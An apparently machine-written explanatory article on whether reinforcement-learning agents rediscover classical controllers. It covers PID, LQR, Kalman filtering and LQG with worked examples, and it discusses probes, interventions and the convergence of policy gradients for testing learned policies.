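# Do reinforcement-learning agents rediscover classical control?

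## What are PID controllers, Kalman filters and learned policies?

A controller is a device or program that adjusts the inputs of a machine or process to keep its behaviour near a target. A car's cruise control, for example, measures the speed, compares it with the speed the driver set, and opens or closes the throttle. Control theory is the mathematics that engineers use to design controllers and predict how they will behave. Two of its best-known tools are the PID controller, which computes an action from the gap between target and measurement, and the Kalman filter, which estimates a quantity from noisy sensor readings.

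Reinforcement learning produces controllers by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. The result is usually a neural network with thousands or millions of parameters, none of them set by hand. When such a network steadies a drone about as well as an engineered controller, it may be doing the same computation or a different one that also works. To tell which, we need to know what the classical designs compute, and for small examples that can be written in a few lines of arithmetic.

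### Feedback and the PID controller

The plant is the system that engineers want to control. In *Learning by Doing*, Weichwald, Mogensen and colleagues (2022) define a controller as a map from measurements of the plant to control inputs. This dependence on measurements is called feedback. Open-loop control instead uses a schedule of inputs fixed beforehand, so it cannot react when something pushes the plant off course.

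The error e is the target minus the measured output. A PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) samples the error at regular intervals of length Δ. Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026), in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, write its law as

u(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·I(t) + Kd·D(t)

where u is the action, I(t) = I(t−1) + Δ·e(t) is the running sum of the error, and D(t) = (e(t) − e(t−1))/Δ is its latest rate of change. The gains Kp, Ki and Kd are constants that somebody has to tune.

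A plant with a single variable x, which should stay at zero, shows why the proportional term is not enough:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + 1

Without control, x loses a tenth of its value at every step while a constant push adds 1, so it climbs to 10 and stays there. With a target of zero, the error is e = −x, so proportional feedback with a gain of Kp = 0.4 applies u = −0.4x. The loop becomes x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 1, which settles at x = 2. This remaining offset, called the steady-state error, persists because cancelling the push takes a nonzero action, and proportional feedback acts only while there is an error. A higher gain reduces the offset, which is 1/(0.1 + Kp), but the loop becomes unstable once Kp reaches 1.9, so every stable gain leaves an offset above 0.5. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) shows the same trade-off on a slower plant. Gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 0.5,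 0.33 and 0.17 after a unit change of target, the response oscillates more with each increase, and the loop is unstable at a gain of 8.

Integral action removes the offset. If we add Ki = 0.1 to the example, with Δ = 1, x rises from zero to about 1.46 at the third step, falls to 0.31 by the tenth, and then settles at zero. The running sum settles at −10, which supplies the constant action of −1 needed to counter the push. If the push later changed to 1.5, the sum would move to −15 without retuning. In general, the sum stops changing only when the error is zero, so any steady state must have zero error. Åström and Murray note that this proof does not require a linear plant, but it does require the loop to settle.

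According to Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design*, early proportional controllers had a bias term called "reset", which operators adjusted by hand until the offset vanished. The integral term automates that adjustment.

Adding the derivative term to the proportional term is equivalent to applying proportional control to a forecast of the error, made by extending its current trend in a straight line over a time Kd/Kp. The derivative term damps oscillation, but it also magnifies sensor noise, because the difference between two noisy readings taken close together is mostly noise.

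### LQR

Engineers can tune gains by hand for one loop, but for a machine with a dozen interacting variables they want a more systematic method. The standard one is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). It assumes that the plant is linear, x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t), where the state x now holds every variable needed to predict the next step, and that the controller can measure all of them. The designer chooses a weight Q for deviations from the target and a weight R for control effort. With one variable, the penalty at each step is Q·x² + R·u², and LQR is the controller that minimises the total penalty.

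Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the solution as linear feedback, u = −L·x, with a gain L that comes out of a calculation called the Riccati recursion. With one variable and B = 1, the cost still to come from state x is S·x², where S solves

S = Q + A²·S − A²·S²/(R + S), and then L = A·S/(R + S)

For the example plant without its push (A = 0.9) and with both weights set to 1, S is 1.48 and L is 0.54. Raising the effort weight to 10 lowers the gain to 0.19. The earlier gain of 0.4 is also an LQR gain, for an effort weight of about 2.27. So a single gain is weak evidence of whether its designer optimised anything, since some set of weights makes it optimal.

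The solution also gives the cost still to come. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that, along the optimal path, this falls at each step by exactly the cost just incurred, so it works as a certificate that the loop is stable. Plain LQR lacks an integral term, so if the constant push returns, the gain of 0.54 leaves a steady-state error of about 1.57. Engineers usually fix this by adding the running sum of the error to the state and solving the problem again.

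### The Kalman filter

LQR assumes the state is known, but real sensors measure it with noise or measure only part of it. The Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of the state. It accounts separately for process noise (random disturbances to the plant itself) and sensor noise (scatter in the readings). For a plant with one variable, it stores an estimate and a variance, which measures how far off the estimate is likely to be, and it repeats two steps.

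- **Predict.** Move the estimate forward with the model, to A × (old estimate) + B × (action). Enlarge the variance to P = A² × (old variance) + (process-noise variance).
- **Update.** When a reading arrives, compute the gain K = P/(P + sensor-noise variance). Move the estimate by K × (reading − prediction) and shrink the variance to (1 − K)·P.

The gain K lies between 0 and 1. It is closer to 0 when the sensor is poor, which keeps the estimate close to the model's prediction, and closer to 1 when the plant is erratic.

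A random walk makes a good worked case: x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t), with readings y(t) = x(t) + v(t), where the noises w and v both have variance 1. Suppose there is no prior information at all. The first gain is then 1, the estimate equals the first reading, and the next prediction has variance 2. The gains that follow are 0.667, 0.625 and 0.619, and after that they hardly move. The resting point comes from a single equation. An update leaves a variance of P/(P + 1), the next step of the walk adds 1, and in the steady state the result has to equal P again:

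P = P/(P + 1) + 1, which is P² − P − 1 = 0

The positive solution is P = 1.618, the golden ratio, and the gain is K = 1.618/2.618 = 0.618. Byström, Lystad and Nyman (2010), in *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem*, credit the observation to Benavoli and colleagues. The filter has now shrunk to one line:

new estimate = 0.382 × (old estimate) + 0.618 × (new reading)

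This is an exponentially weighted running average. The latest reading has a weight of 0.618, the one before it 0.236, then 0.090 and 0.034. The variance after each update is 0.618, compared with 1 for a single reading, so the averaging cuts the squared error by 38%.

Other noise levels change only the weight. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) gives the steady gain as K = (−q + √(q² + 4q))/2, where q is the process-noise variance divided by the sensor-noise variance. The gain is 0.095 at q = 0.01 and 0.92 at q = 10. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) converts the gain into a memory length of −1/ln(1 − K) steps, which is about one step for the worked case and about ten for q = 0.01. Someone who didn't know Kalman's work could therefore find the optimal filter for a random walk by tuning one number, and a trained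 network that averages its inputs may have done only that.

With several variables, the variance and the gain become matrices. If the plant and sensors do not change over time, these matrices still settle to fixed values under two conditions, which *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) calls controllability and observability. Roughly, controllability means that the noise affects every part of the state that matters, and observability means that the readings carry information about those parts.

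A spatial filter applies weights to readings from neighbouring places, such as a row of pressure sensors along a wing. Suppose the weights are ¼, ½ and ¼ on the left neighbour, the sensor itself and the right neighbour. If the sensors have independent noise of variance 1, the combination has noise of variance 0.375. However, the filter also blurs sharp changes, so a step in the readings of 0, 0, 4, 4 becomes a ramp through 1 and 3. Weights of −1, 2 and −1 detect edges instead. They return zero wherever the readings are flat and −4 and 4 on the two sides of the step, but they also amplify noise.

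### LQG and the separation principle

Feeding the Kalman filter's estimate to an LQR gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian controller, or LQG. Zhu explains that if the plant is linear, the cost quadratic and the noise Gaussian (bell-shaped), the optimal action is u = −L × (estimate), where L is the same gain that would be optimal if the state were measured perfectly. This is the separation principle. It lets an engineer design the filter from the noise and the regulator from the cost weights separately.

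The random walk again makes this concrete. Let the controller push it, so that x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), and charge x² + u² per step. Byström and colleagues show that the golden ratio governs this regulator too: S is 1.618 and L is 0.618, the same pair of numbers as in the filter. The coincidence has a reason, since estimation and regulation lead to Riccati equations of the same form. The complete LQG controller predicts the effect of its last action, corrects the prediction with a gain of 0.618, and multiplies the result by −0.618. Substituting one line into the other gives

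u(t) = 0.146u(t−1) − 0.382y(t)

In this collapsed form, the controller behaves identically, but no variable is labelled "estimate" any more. LQG is optimal for the assumed model, but it has no guaranteed stability margin when the real plant differs from that model.

### Reinforcement learning

LQR and the Kalman filter start from a model of the plant. Reinforcement learning is used when there is no model or the model is too complicated to solve. The learner, or agent, follows a policy, which is a rule that turns observations into actions, often with some randomness. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that rates the result, and the aim is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. If the reward is −(Q·x² + R·u²), this is the LQR objective with the sign flipped. The value of a state is the expected sum of rewards from that state onward, usually with later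 rewards weighted somewhat less.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected sum. Vernade and colleagues state the theorem behind them, by which this direction is an average, over the states and actions that the policy produces, of

(value of the action) × (gradient of the action's log-probability)

The formula doesn't require a derivative of the plant, so it works even when the plant is a black box. For example, if the policy is u = −k·x plus a little random noise, with k = 0.4, the typical action at x = 2 is −0.8. If the noise once makes the action −1.2, and the rewards afterwards are better than usual for that state, the update makes −1.2 more likely at x = 2, which here means raising k. Many such updates move k towards a better value. For linear plants with quadratic costs, gradient methods can provably reach the LQR gain.

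These nudges are very noisy when they depend on the observed outcome of each run. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second function, the critic, alongside the policy, which is called the actor. The critic predicts the value of an action, and the method uses this prediction in place of the observed outcome. This reduces the noise but introduces bias, because the critic's predictions are partly wrong, especially early in training. Model-free methods of this kind never build an explicit model of the plant. Model-based methods learn to predict the plant's next state, which is close to what control engineers call system identification, and use the predictions to plan.

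### Partial observability and memory

A policy that chooses each action from the current reading alone does well only if that reading reveals the state, which it often does not. A single camera image shows where a ball is but not how fast it is moving, and a noisy altimeter gives only an approximate height. This is called partial observability, and it means a good policy has to depend on the history of readings and actions.

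The history of observations and actions grows without limit, but the belief summarizes it without losing anything relevant. The belief is the probability distribution over the present state given that history. It follows the same two-step cycle as the Kalman filter, and Zhu derives this cycle in general form. The prediction step pushes the old distribution through the plant's dynamics, and the update step multiplies the result by the likelihood of the new reading and rescales it. With a linear plant and Gaussian noise, the distribution stays Gaussian, so an estimate and a variance describe it fully, and the cycle is the Kalman filter. In most other cases the belief has no such compact form, and engineers approximate it. Outside the LQG setting, the best action can also depend on the whole distribution, not just its mean. For example, if a robot may be on either side of a wall, its mean position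 can be inside the wall, where the robot cannot be.

Reinforcement learning usually handles history with a recurrent network. The network keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, and at every time step computes a new list from the old one and the latest observation. Another set of weights, the readout, turns the hidden state into an action. Training adjusts all the weights to increase reward. It doesn't require the hidden state to contain an estimate, a variance or a running sum.

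The classical designs have this recurrent form too. The steady Kalman filter for the random walk is a recurrent network with one hidden number. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues write PID in the same form, with two stored numbers, the running integral and the last error, and three readout weights that convert one-to-one into Kp, Ki and Kd. This is a standard way of writing a PID controller, and they do not present it as new. They also prove a limit on the LSTM, a popular type of recurrent network whose hidden numbers stay between −1 and 1. Under a constant error, the integral term grows without limit while the LSTM's output cannot, so an LSTM of any size can imitate integral action for a limited time but never reproduce it exactly. This probably matters less in practice, because real motors and valves also have limited output.

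### One root, two traditions, and PID in the factory

Optimal control and reinforcement learning both grew out of dynamic programming, Richard Bellman's method for making decisions over time. In its central equation, the value of a state is the best achievable sum of the immediate reward and the value of the next state. In the LQR problem the value is a quadratic function, and the Riccati recursion solves Bellman's equation exactly. For most other plants, the computation needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Reinforcement learning fits approximate solutions to samples of experience. University courses have begun to teach optimal control and reinforcement learning together. Lee's (2026) lecture notes, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, run from basic optimisation through LQR to actor-critic methods and connect these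 topics through value functions and Bellman recursions.

The two communities nevertheless developed different habits. According to Vernade and colleagues, adaptive control, in which a controller retunes itself as the system it controls changes, developed in the 1960s for aircraft and industrial plants. A failed experiment could wreck the equipment, so control engineers put stability ahead of optimality and expected a mathematical guarantee with each new design. Reinforcement learning came out of computer science and the study of learning in brains. Its researchers worked mostly in simulators, where crashes do no physical damage, and judged methods by benchmark scores. The fields have since moved closer together, but this difference still shapes what each accepts as evidence that a controller is good.

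Neither LQG nor reinforcement learning has displaced PID. Åström and Murray cite a 2002 survey by Desborough and Miller of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, which found that 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID. They also cite a count from more than 100 boiler-turbine units in China's Guangdong province, where 94.4% of the controllers were PI (PID without the derivative term), 3.7% were full PID, and 1.9% were more advanced. *Industry engagement with control research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2018 poll in which 91% of 66 members of an industry committee rated the practical impact of PID as high, compared with 64% for estimation and filtering and 18% for adaptive control. These figures are old and lean towards the process industries, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about robots or drones. PID still seems to be the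 most common choice, though, and Félix-Arredondo and colleagues described most feedback loops as PID in late 2026.

PID remains widely used partly because it needs no model of the plant and has only three numbers to tune. Its integral term also corrects the most common complaint, a constant offset, whatever the cause. Advanced controllers often sit a level above and send targets to PID loops, which handle the fast control of motors and valves. Regulation also slows change. Commercial aircraft still fly on PID loops, with gains that vary with the flight condition, and Samad and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the slow and costly certification of flight software.

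## What would show that an agent has rediscovered a classical controller?

The claim that an agent has rediscovered a classical controller has three versions. The weakest is that the learned policy scores about as well as the controller. A stronger version is that the two choose the same action after any history of sensor readings. The strongest is that they also share an internal computation, so that the network holds, for example, something that works as a Kalman filter's estimate.

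Test scores can settle whether the two controllers perform equally well. Showing that their input-output maps agree requires feeding both the same inputs, including ones that neither would meet in normal operation. A claim about internal computation also requires experiments that change what the network stores.

### Equal performance

Performance is weak evidence about the controller behind it, because costs are usually flat near the optimum. Take the plant x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) with both cost weights set to 1, where the LQR gain is 0.54. For any stabilising gain k, the total cost is

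(1 + k²)/(1 − (0.9 − k)²)

times the square of the starting state. This comes to 1.48 at the optimum and 1.55 at both k = 0.4 and k = 0.7. So the gain can be off by a quarter in either direction for less than 5% of extra cost, and training has little signal with which to correct it.

*Quantum Control based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example of this difficulty. Confirming that a learned controller was worse than the optimal one took a thousand simulated episodes, or two million control steps. Plots of the control force against the particle's mean position and momentum were more informative. They showed that the learned force had qualitatively the same shape as the optimal one, with artefacts that the paper tentatively attributes to the network settling early on some of the available control choices.

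### PID as an exact recurrent network

For PID, the claim that a network computes the same map has an exact form. At each step, the two-number recurrent network that Félix-Arredondo and colleagues describe adds Δ·e(t) to its running integral I and overwrites its stored error with the new one. They prove that it is exactly a PID controller when its action is

u(t) = c₁·I(t−1) + c₂·e(t−1) + c₀·e(t)

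with c₁ = Ki, c₂ = −Kd/Δ and c₀ = Kp + Δ·Ki + Kd/Δ. The proof substitutes the definitions of I(t) and D(t) into the PID law and collects terms. It also runs backwards, which gives Ki = c₁, Kd = −Δ·c₂ and Kp = c₀ − Δ·c₁ + c₂. With Δ = 1 and gains Kp = 0.4, Ki = 0.1 and Kd = 0.2, for example, the three weights are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.7, and no other gains produce those weights. The equality holds for every error sequence and every sampling period.

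In a network of this shape, the gains can be read off the weights. Most trained policies have a different shape, so their behaviour has to be tested. The same paper's check on its own algebra is a good model for such a test. It used 10,000 error sequences of up to 2,048 steps, made of white noise, random switching, ramps and mixtures of sine waves, at scales from 0.001 to 1,000. It measured the largest gap between the actions of the PID law and those of its recurrent versions, which agreed to numerical precision. Few learned policies would pass at all those scales, since most have bounded outputs, but it is useful to know the scale at which a policy starts to fail.

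### One filter, many internal forms

The same PID controller can look different inside. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues also give its incremental form,

u(t) = u(t−1) + a₀·e(t) + a₁·e(t−1) + a₂·e(t−2)

where the example gains become 0.7, −0.8 and 0.2. This version stores its last action and two past errors. It has no variable for the running integral, yet from matching starting values it produces the same actions forever.

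The random-walk filter, with its weights of 0.382 and 0.618, allows even more freedom. Suppose a network stores m, which is −3 times the estimate:

m(t) = 0.382m(t−1) − 1.854y(t), with the estimate read out as −m/3

A network that stores −3 times its state estimate and divides by −3 in its readout implements the same filter as one that stores the estimate itself. The reward depends only on the actions, so it does not favour either version. With several variables, the network can also mix them by storing T × (estimate), where T is any invertible matrix, and undoing the mixing in its readout. Control engineers call this a similarity transformation. *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part I* (2023) explains that it turns a memory update A, input weights B and readout C into TAT⁻¹, TB and CT⁻¹ without changing the input-output behaviour. For this reason, *Analysis of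 the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (Zheng, Tang and Li, 2021) describes the optimal LQG controller as unique only in its input-output behaviour.

If two linear controllers compute the same map and neither has more memory than it needs, their internals are also the same up to a change of coordinates. The claim about internal computation therefore adds something only when the network has nonlinearities or extra memory, and trained networks usually have both.

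Two theories of a network can also seem to conflict when they differ only in coordinates. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that a recurrent policy's memory need not hold the full belief, only the gradient of the value function, which is the part the optimal action depends on. In the LQG case, the memory they derive is P times the Kalman estimate, where P comes from the Riccati equation. If P is invertible, linear probes can recover either quantity whenever they can recover the other, so probing cannot decide between the two descriptions.

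The collapsed LQG controller for the random walk, u(t) = 0.146u(t−1) − 0.382y(t), is a more extreme case. Its action is −0.618 times the Kalman estimate, so multiplying the action by −1.618 recovers the estimate. Any network that outputs the right actions in this problem therefore "contains" the estimate, however it computes them.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines shared computation more strictly. An algorithm describes a network if some translation between their variables ensures that overwriting a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as overwriting the matching part of the network. The translation needs limits, though. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if it can be arbitrarily complicated, any network maps onto any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. On one language task, they perfectly matched an algorithm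 to randomly initialised language models, even though those models cannot do the task.

Restricting the translation to linear maps avoids this problem. The restriction also seems natural for a Kalman filter, since the changes of coordinates that keep a linear filter linear are themselves linear. However, a network that stores the estimate in a nonlinear code would fail the test.

### The resemblance that comes for free

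Near its target, almost any policy looks like a PD controller, which is PID without the integral term. Suppose the policy is a smooth function π(e, v) of the error e and its rate of change v, and that it does nothing when both are zero. Taylor's theorem then gives, for small e and v,

u ≈ (∂π/∂e)·e + (∂π/∂v)·v

where both slopes are those at the target. This is the PD law, and the slopes are Kp and Kd. An untrained policy satisfies it too. Even the signs of the gains carry little information. The plant x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) is stable only for gains between −0.1 and 1.9, so nearly any policy that keeps it stable will have a positive gain.

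The size of the gains is more informative, if it is predicted in advance. Since 0.4 and 0.54 are both LQR gains for some choice of weights, the comparison has to use the weights in the agent's actual reward. It also has to use the agent's horizon. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues compute PID gains (Kp, Ki, Kd) of 0.5, 0.045 and 0.545 for an example plant when the cost covers only the next step. The LQR for the linear part of that plant, with the same weights but an infinite horizon, has gains of 0.558, 0.130 and 0.831. An agent trained over a long horizon would therefore appear to have the wrong gains if it were compared with the one-step controller.

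The range over which the gains hold also matters. The policy u = −2·tanh(0.27x) has the LQR gain of 0.54 at x = 0, but at x = 5 its action is only −1.75, a gain of 0.35.

A smooth policy does not automatically have integral action. A policy that acts only on the present error and its rate cannot have it. Linearising a recurrent network gives a linear memory, but the values in that memory generally decay, and an exact integral must keep its whole value from step to step. Even slow decay leaves an offset. In the earlier example with a constant push, a true integral term cut the offset from 2 to zero. If the running sum instead loses 10% of its value per step, x settles at 0.67, and if it loses 1% per step, x settles at 0.095.

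Filtering offers a similarly sharp test because the right averaging weight changes with the noise. If agents trained separately at the three noise levels worked out earlier ended up with weights of 0.095, 0.618 and 0.92, it would be hard to call that a coincidence. A single weight near 0.618 would be weaker evidence, since many networks average their inputs and one could land near that value by luck.

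### Measuring the map from outside

Local linearisation measures the slopes in the Taylor formula directly. *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2024) treats the matrix of a policy's slopes at the target as a gain matrix and compares it with the optimal gain from the Riccati equation. But its stability proof assumes that training brings the two close, so the proof is not evidence that training does so.

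A real aircraft provides measurements. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) describes a learned controller that flew a small drone about as well as the PID controller of ArduPlane, an open-source autopilot, apart from a steady-state error. The researchers varied one input at a time around level flight and recorded the slopes:

| Input and the control surface it moves | Learned policy | PID autopilot |
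|---|---|---|
| Roll error, aileron | 1.268 | 1.630 |
| Pitch error, elevator | −3.320 | −1.081 |
| Integrated roll error, aileron | −0.005 | 0.052 |
| Integrated pitch error, elevator | 0.006 | −0.052 |
| Roll rate, aileron | −0.008 | −0.024 |
| Pitch rate, elevator | 0.223 | 0.031 |

The paper calls the gains similar overall, which seems generous because the agent's pitch gain is three times the autopilot's, its pitch-rate gain is seven times the autopilot's, and both integral gains have the opposite sign. The signs differ because of the linearisation. The response to the integrated error is roughly cubic, with its direction reversed in a small region around level flight, so a slope measured over a wider range would describe it better.

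A second pitfall is that the table has no row for the policy's previous action, which had the largest influence on its next one. This dependence can make the long-run gain very different from the immediate one. In the controller u(t) = 0.8u(t−1) + 0.1e(t), the slope with respect to the error is 0.1, but a constant error e eventually produces an action of 0.5e, five times what the slope alone would give.

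Frequency response deals with memory by feeding the policy small sine waves of error and measuring the size and timing of the resulting actions. For a PID controller and waves that are slow compared with the sampling, the ratio of action to error at frequency ω is

√(Kp² + (Kd·ω − Ki/ω)²)

The integral term dominates slow waves and delays the action by up to a quarter of a cycle, while the derivative term dominates fast waves and advances it. If the integral is leaky, the ratio of action amplitude to input amplitude stops growing as the waves get slower. With a leak of 1% per step, the ratio levels off at periods of around 600 steps, so a short test would miss it. Repeating the test at several amplitudes shows whether the policy is linear, because a linear controller's ratio stays the same.

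Step and impulse tests on the complete loop are cruder but quick. In *Extended Radial Basis Function Controller for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), policies trained with two standard methods, DDPG and PILCO, had nonzero steady-state errors in these tests, and the DDPG policy could oscillate around the operating point.

### Why regression on PID features can fail

Another approach is to record a policy's actions and fit them with the three PID terms: the error, its integral and its derivative. *A Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Approach for PID Design* (2022) gets PID gains this way from runs of a learned policy. The fit always produces three gains, whether or not the policy resembles PID, so the gains mean little without a measure of how closely the fit matches the policy's actions.

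Even a perfect fit can leave the gains undetermined. If a purely proportional policy with a gain of 0.4 controls the plant x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), the error halves at every step. The previous error was therefore twice the present one, so D(t) = e(t) − 2e(t) = −e(t). Gains of Kp = 0.4 and Kd = 0 fit the data perfectly, but so do 0.9 and 0.5, or 1.4 and 1. Including the running sum of errors doesn't help if the regression has a constant term, because over such a run the sum equals a constant minus the present error. A better controller makes errors die away faster along the same few paths, which leaves less information in the data about its gains.

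Disturbances break the exact linear relation between the features but often leave them nearly collinear. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues prove that the gains are not unique when Σ, the matrix of average products of the features, is singular. When Σ is invertible, the squared error of the gains in their least-squares setting grows with the trace of Σ⁻¹. For two features with unit variance and correlation r, this trace is 2/(1 − r²), which is about 50 times as large at r = 0.99 as at r = 0.

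The answer also depends on which states the plant visits most. For a version of its example plant with a quadratic nonlinearity, the same paper derives a one-step optimal controller with an extra term, −0.109e². Fitting PID features to this one controller gives Kp = 0.5 if the errors are centred on zero and 0.358 if they are centred on 0.5.

Engineers face a related problem when they identify plants from closed-loop data. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) shows with a small example that parameters uniquely determined by open-loop data may not be uniquely determined by closed-loop data. Feedback also makes the plant's inputs depend on past noise, which biases a plain regression. The remedy in *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) is to inject a known test signal and rely on the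 variation it causes.

Someone with the policy network can run a better test by disconnecting it from the plant and feeding it any error sequence, which removes the collinearity. But the network may behave oddly on sequences unlike its training data, so it makes sense to start from recorded runs and add disturbances of increasing size.

### Probes and interventions

A linear probe tests whether a regression can read a quantity, such as the Kalman estimate, from the hidden state. High accuracy can be misleading because a flexible probe may learn the task itself. To check for this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes also training the same probe on randomly assigned labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, explains that when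 selectivity is low, one cannot tell whether the probe used relevant structure in the network or spurious features.

Probes of controllers need further baselines. One is a regression on the present observation alone. Leeftink and colleagues compare their probes with what can be linearly decoded from the plant's state. Another is a probe of an untrained network of the same size, since random recurrent networks also keep a fading trace of past inputs, from which a regression can often compute a running average.

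The choice of data matters for probes, as it does for PID regression, because a good controller visits a narrow range of states in which many quantities are correlated. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) fitted its probes on random play instead of the agent's own behaviour, which removed this skew and made the signal clearer.

A quantity that a probe can read from the network may still have no effect on the action, so the next step is to change it. For classical designs, we can calculate the effect precisely. If we add 1 to the estimate in the random-walk filter and keep the readings the same, the disturbance should shrink to 0.382, then 0.146, then 0.056. If we add 1 to a PID controller's running integral and keep the errors the same, the action should shift by Ki and stay shifted. Passing such tests for changes of several sizes would show much more similarity between the network and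 the classical design than a good probe score could.

Researchers have used interventions like this on recurrent agents, though mostly outside classical control. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that adding probe-derived vectors to a puzzle-playing agent's memory changed its behaviour over whole episodes. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the level in the specific suboptimal way the researchers had chosen.

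In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed the hidden states of agents in mazes and video games. The trained networks returned to their previous cycle of activity, while small disturbances grew in random networks. This recovery is a sign of stability, which a Kalman filter shares with many other designs, so the rate of recovery would be more informative.

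Deleting parts of a network gives weaker evidence. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) silenced groups of units in networks trained to swing up or balance a pole. Silencing up to half of the first layer generally made no difference in the balancing task, and some deletions raised the score in the swing-up tasks. These results show that the networks have redundant units, but they reveal very little about the control law.

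If deleting only the direction that a probe uses does no harm, the controller may still rely on an estimate, because the same information can be present in other directions. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) demonstrated this redundancy in sequence models that track simple states such as bracket depth. After the deletion, a newly fitted probe recovered the original accuracy. Jiang's remedy is to keep deleting directions until no linear probe beats chance, and then to compare the damage with that from deleting equally many random directions. In two pretrained models, the repeated deletions reduced relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while the random deletions reduced it by less than 0.03.

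### Rival explanations for a match

A policy that passes these tests may match the classical controller only because that controller is optimal. An LQG problem has only one optimal map, so any method that optimises well enough will arrive at it, and the match is then mainly evidence that training worked. Training an agent on a plant whose best controller is not classical can distinguish convergence to the optimum from a bias towards the classical form. On the quadratic plant above, an agent trained on the one-step cost should learn the −0.109e² term if it is converging to the optimum. If it had the capacity to learn this term but stayed with plain PID, that would suggest a bias towards the classical form.

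An agent may also resemble a classical controller because of its architecture. *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022) adds a neural network to an LQR controller and subtracts the network's own slope at the target. The combined controller therefore has exactly the LQR gain there, whatever the network's weights.

*Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe, 2026) analyses a less deliberate case. Its policies are networks with one input, one hidden layer and no constant terms, whose units pass positive signals unchanged and block negative ones. Every such network is a proportional controller with one gain for positive states and another for negative states, even before training. Running the same tests on untrained copies of a network exposes this kind of resemblance. In this case, training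 could have found only the values of the gains.

Finally, the designer may have supplied the classical structure. The drone's policy received integrated errors among its inputs, so it only had to learn to use an integral, not to compute one. The training objective also penalised abrupt changes in action, which probably explains why the previous action had so much influence. Retraining without the integrated errors or the smoothness penalty would show how much of the structure the agent can find on its own.

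## When does theory predict that learning will arrive at the classical controller?

If a learned policy matches a classical controller only because both are optimal, the match should appear wherever training reliably finds the optimum. Researchers have proved that training does so for a few standard problems. The guarantees are strongest for LQR, where the agent measures the whole state and adjusts a matrix of gains. Guarantees for PID and controllers with memory require more assumptions, and on most nonlinear plants theory predicts the policy only near the target.

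### LQR

Take the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) with a cost of x² + u² per step and the policy u = −kx. Each step multiplies the state by 1 − k, so the total cost from x = 1 is a geometric series with the sum

J(k) = (1 + k²)/(2k − k²)

for gains between 0 and 2. Outside that range the state never dies away and the cost is infinite. The lowest cost, 1.618, is at k = 0.618, which is also the gain that the Riccati equation gives.

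Gradient descent can find this gain using only the slope of the cost, which is

J′(k) = 2(k² + k − 1)/(2k − k²)²

At k = 0.3 the cost is 2.14 and the slope is −4.69, so with a step size of 0.05 the first step raises the gain by 0.23, to about 0.53, and lowers the cost to 1.64. The next two steps raise the gain to 0.56 and 0.58, and after ten steps it is about 0.615.

This one-variable cost is convex (it curves upwards everywhere), so descent can stop only at the minimum. With more variables, the cost is not convex in general. Suppose a plant has two variables and its next state equals the action. One controller sets the first variable to four times the second and the second to zero, so the state reaches zero after two steps. Swapping the roles of the variables gives a second controller that works equally well. The average of the two controllers sets each variable to twice the other, so the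 state doubles at every step. The cost is therefore finite at two gain matrices and infinite halfway between them, which is impossible for a convex function.

Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that gradient descent on the gain matrix K still converges to the LQR gain. The first K must stabilise the plant, the starting states must vary in every direction, and the steps must be small enough. The reason is visible in their formula for the gradient, which is 2·E·Σ, with

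E = (R + BᵀPB)·K − BᵀPA

Here xᵀPx is the total cost from state x under the current K, and Σ is the sum of xxᵀ over the states the plant visits. If Σ is invertible, the gradient is zero only where E = 0, which means K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA. The LQR gain satisfies this equation, and descent has no other stationary point. In the one-variable example at k = 0.3, E is −1.20 and Σ is 1.96, which again gives a slope of −4.69.

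Fazel and colleagues also prove a stronger property, gradient domination:

(cost of K) − (lowest cost) ≤ λ × (size of the gradient)²

where λ is a constant that depends on the problem. It rules out plateaus, because a small gradient means that the cost is already close to the minimum.

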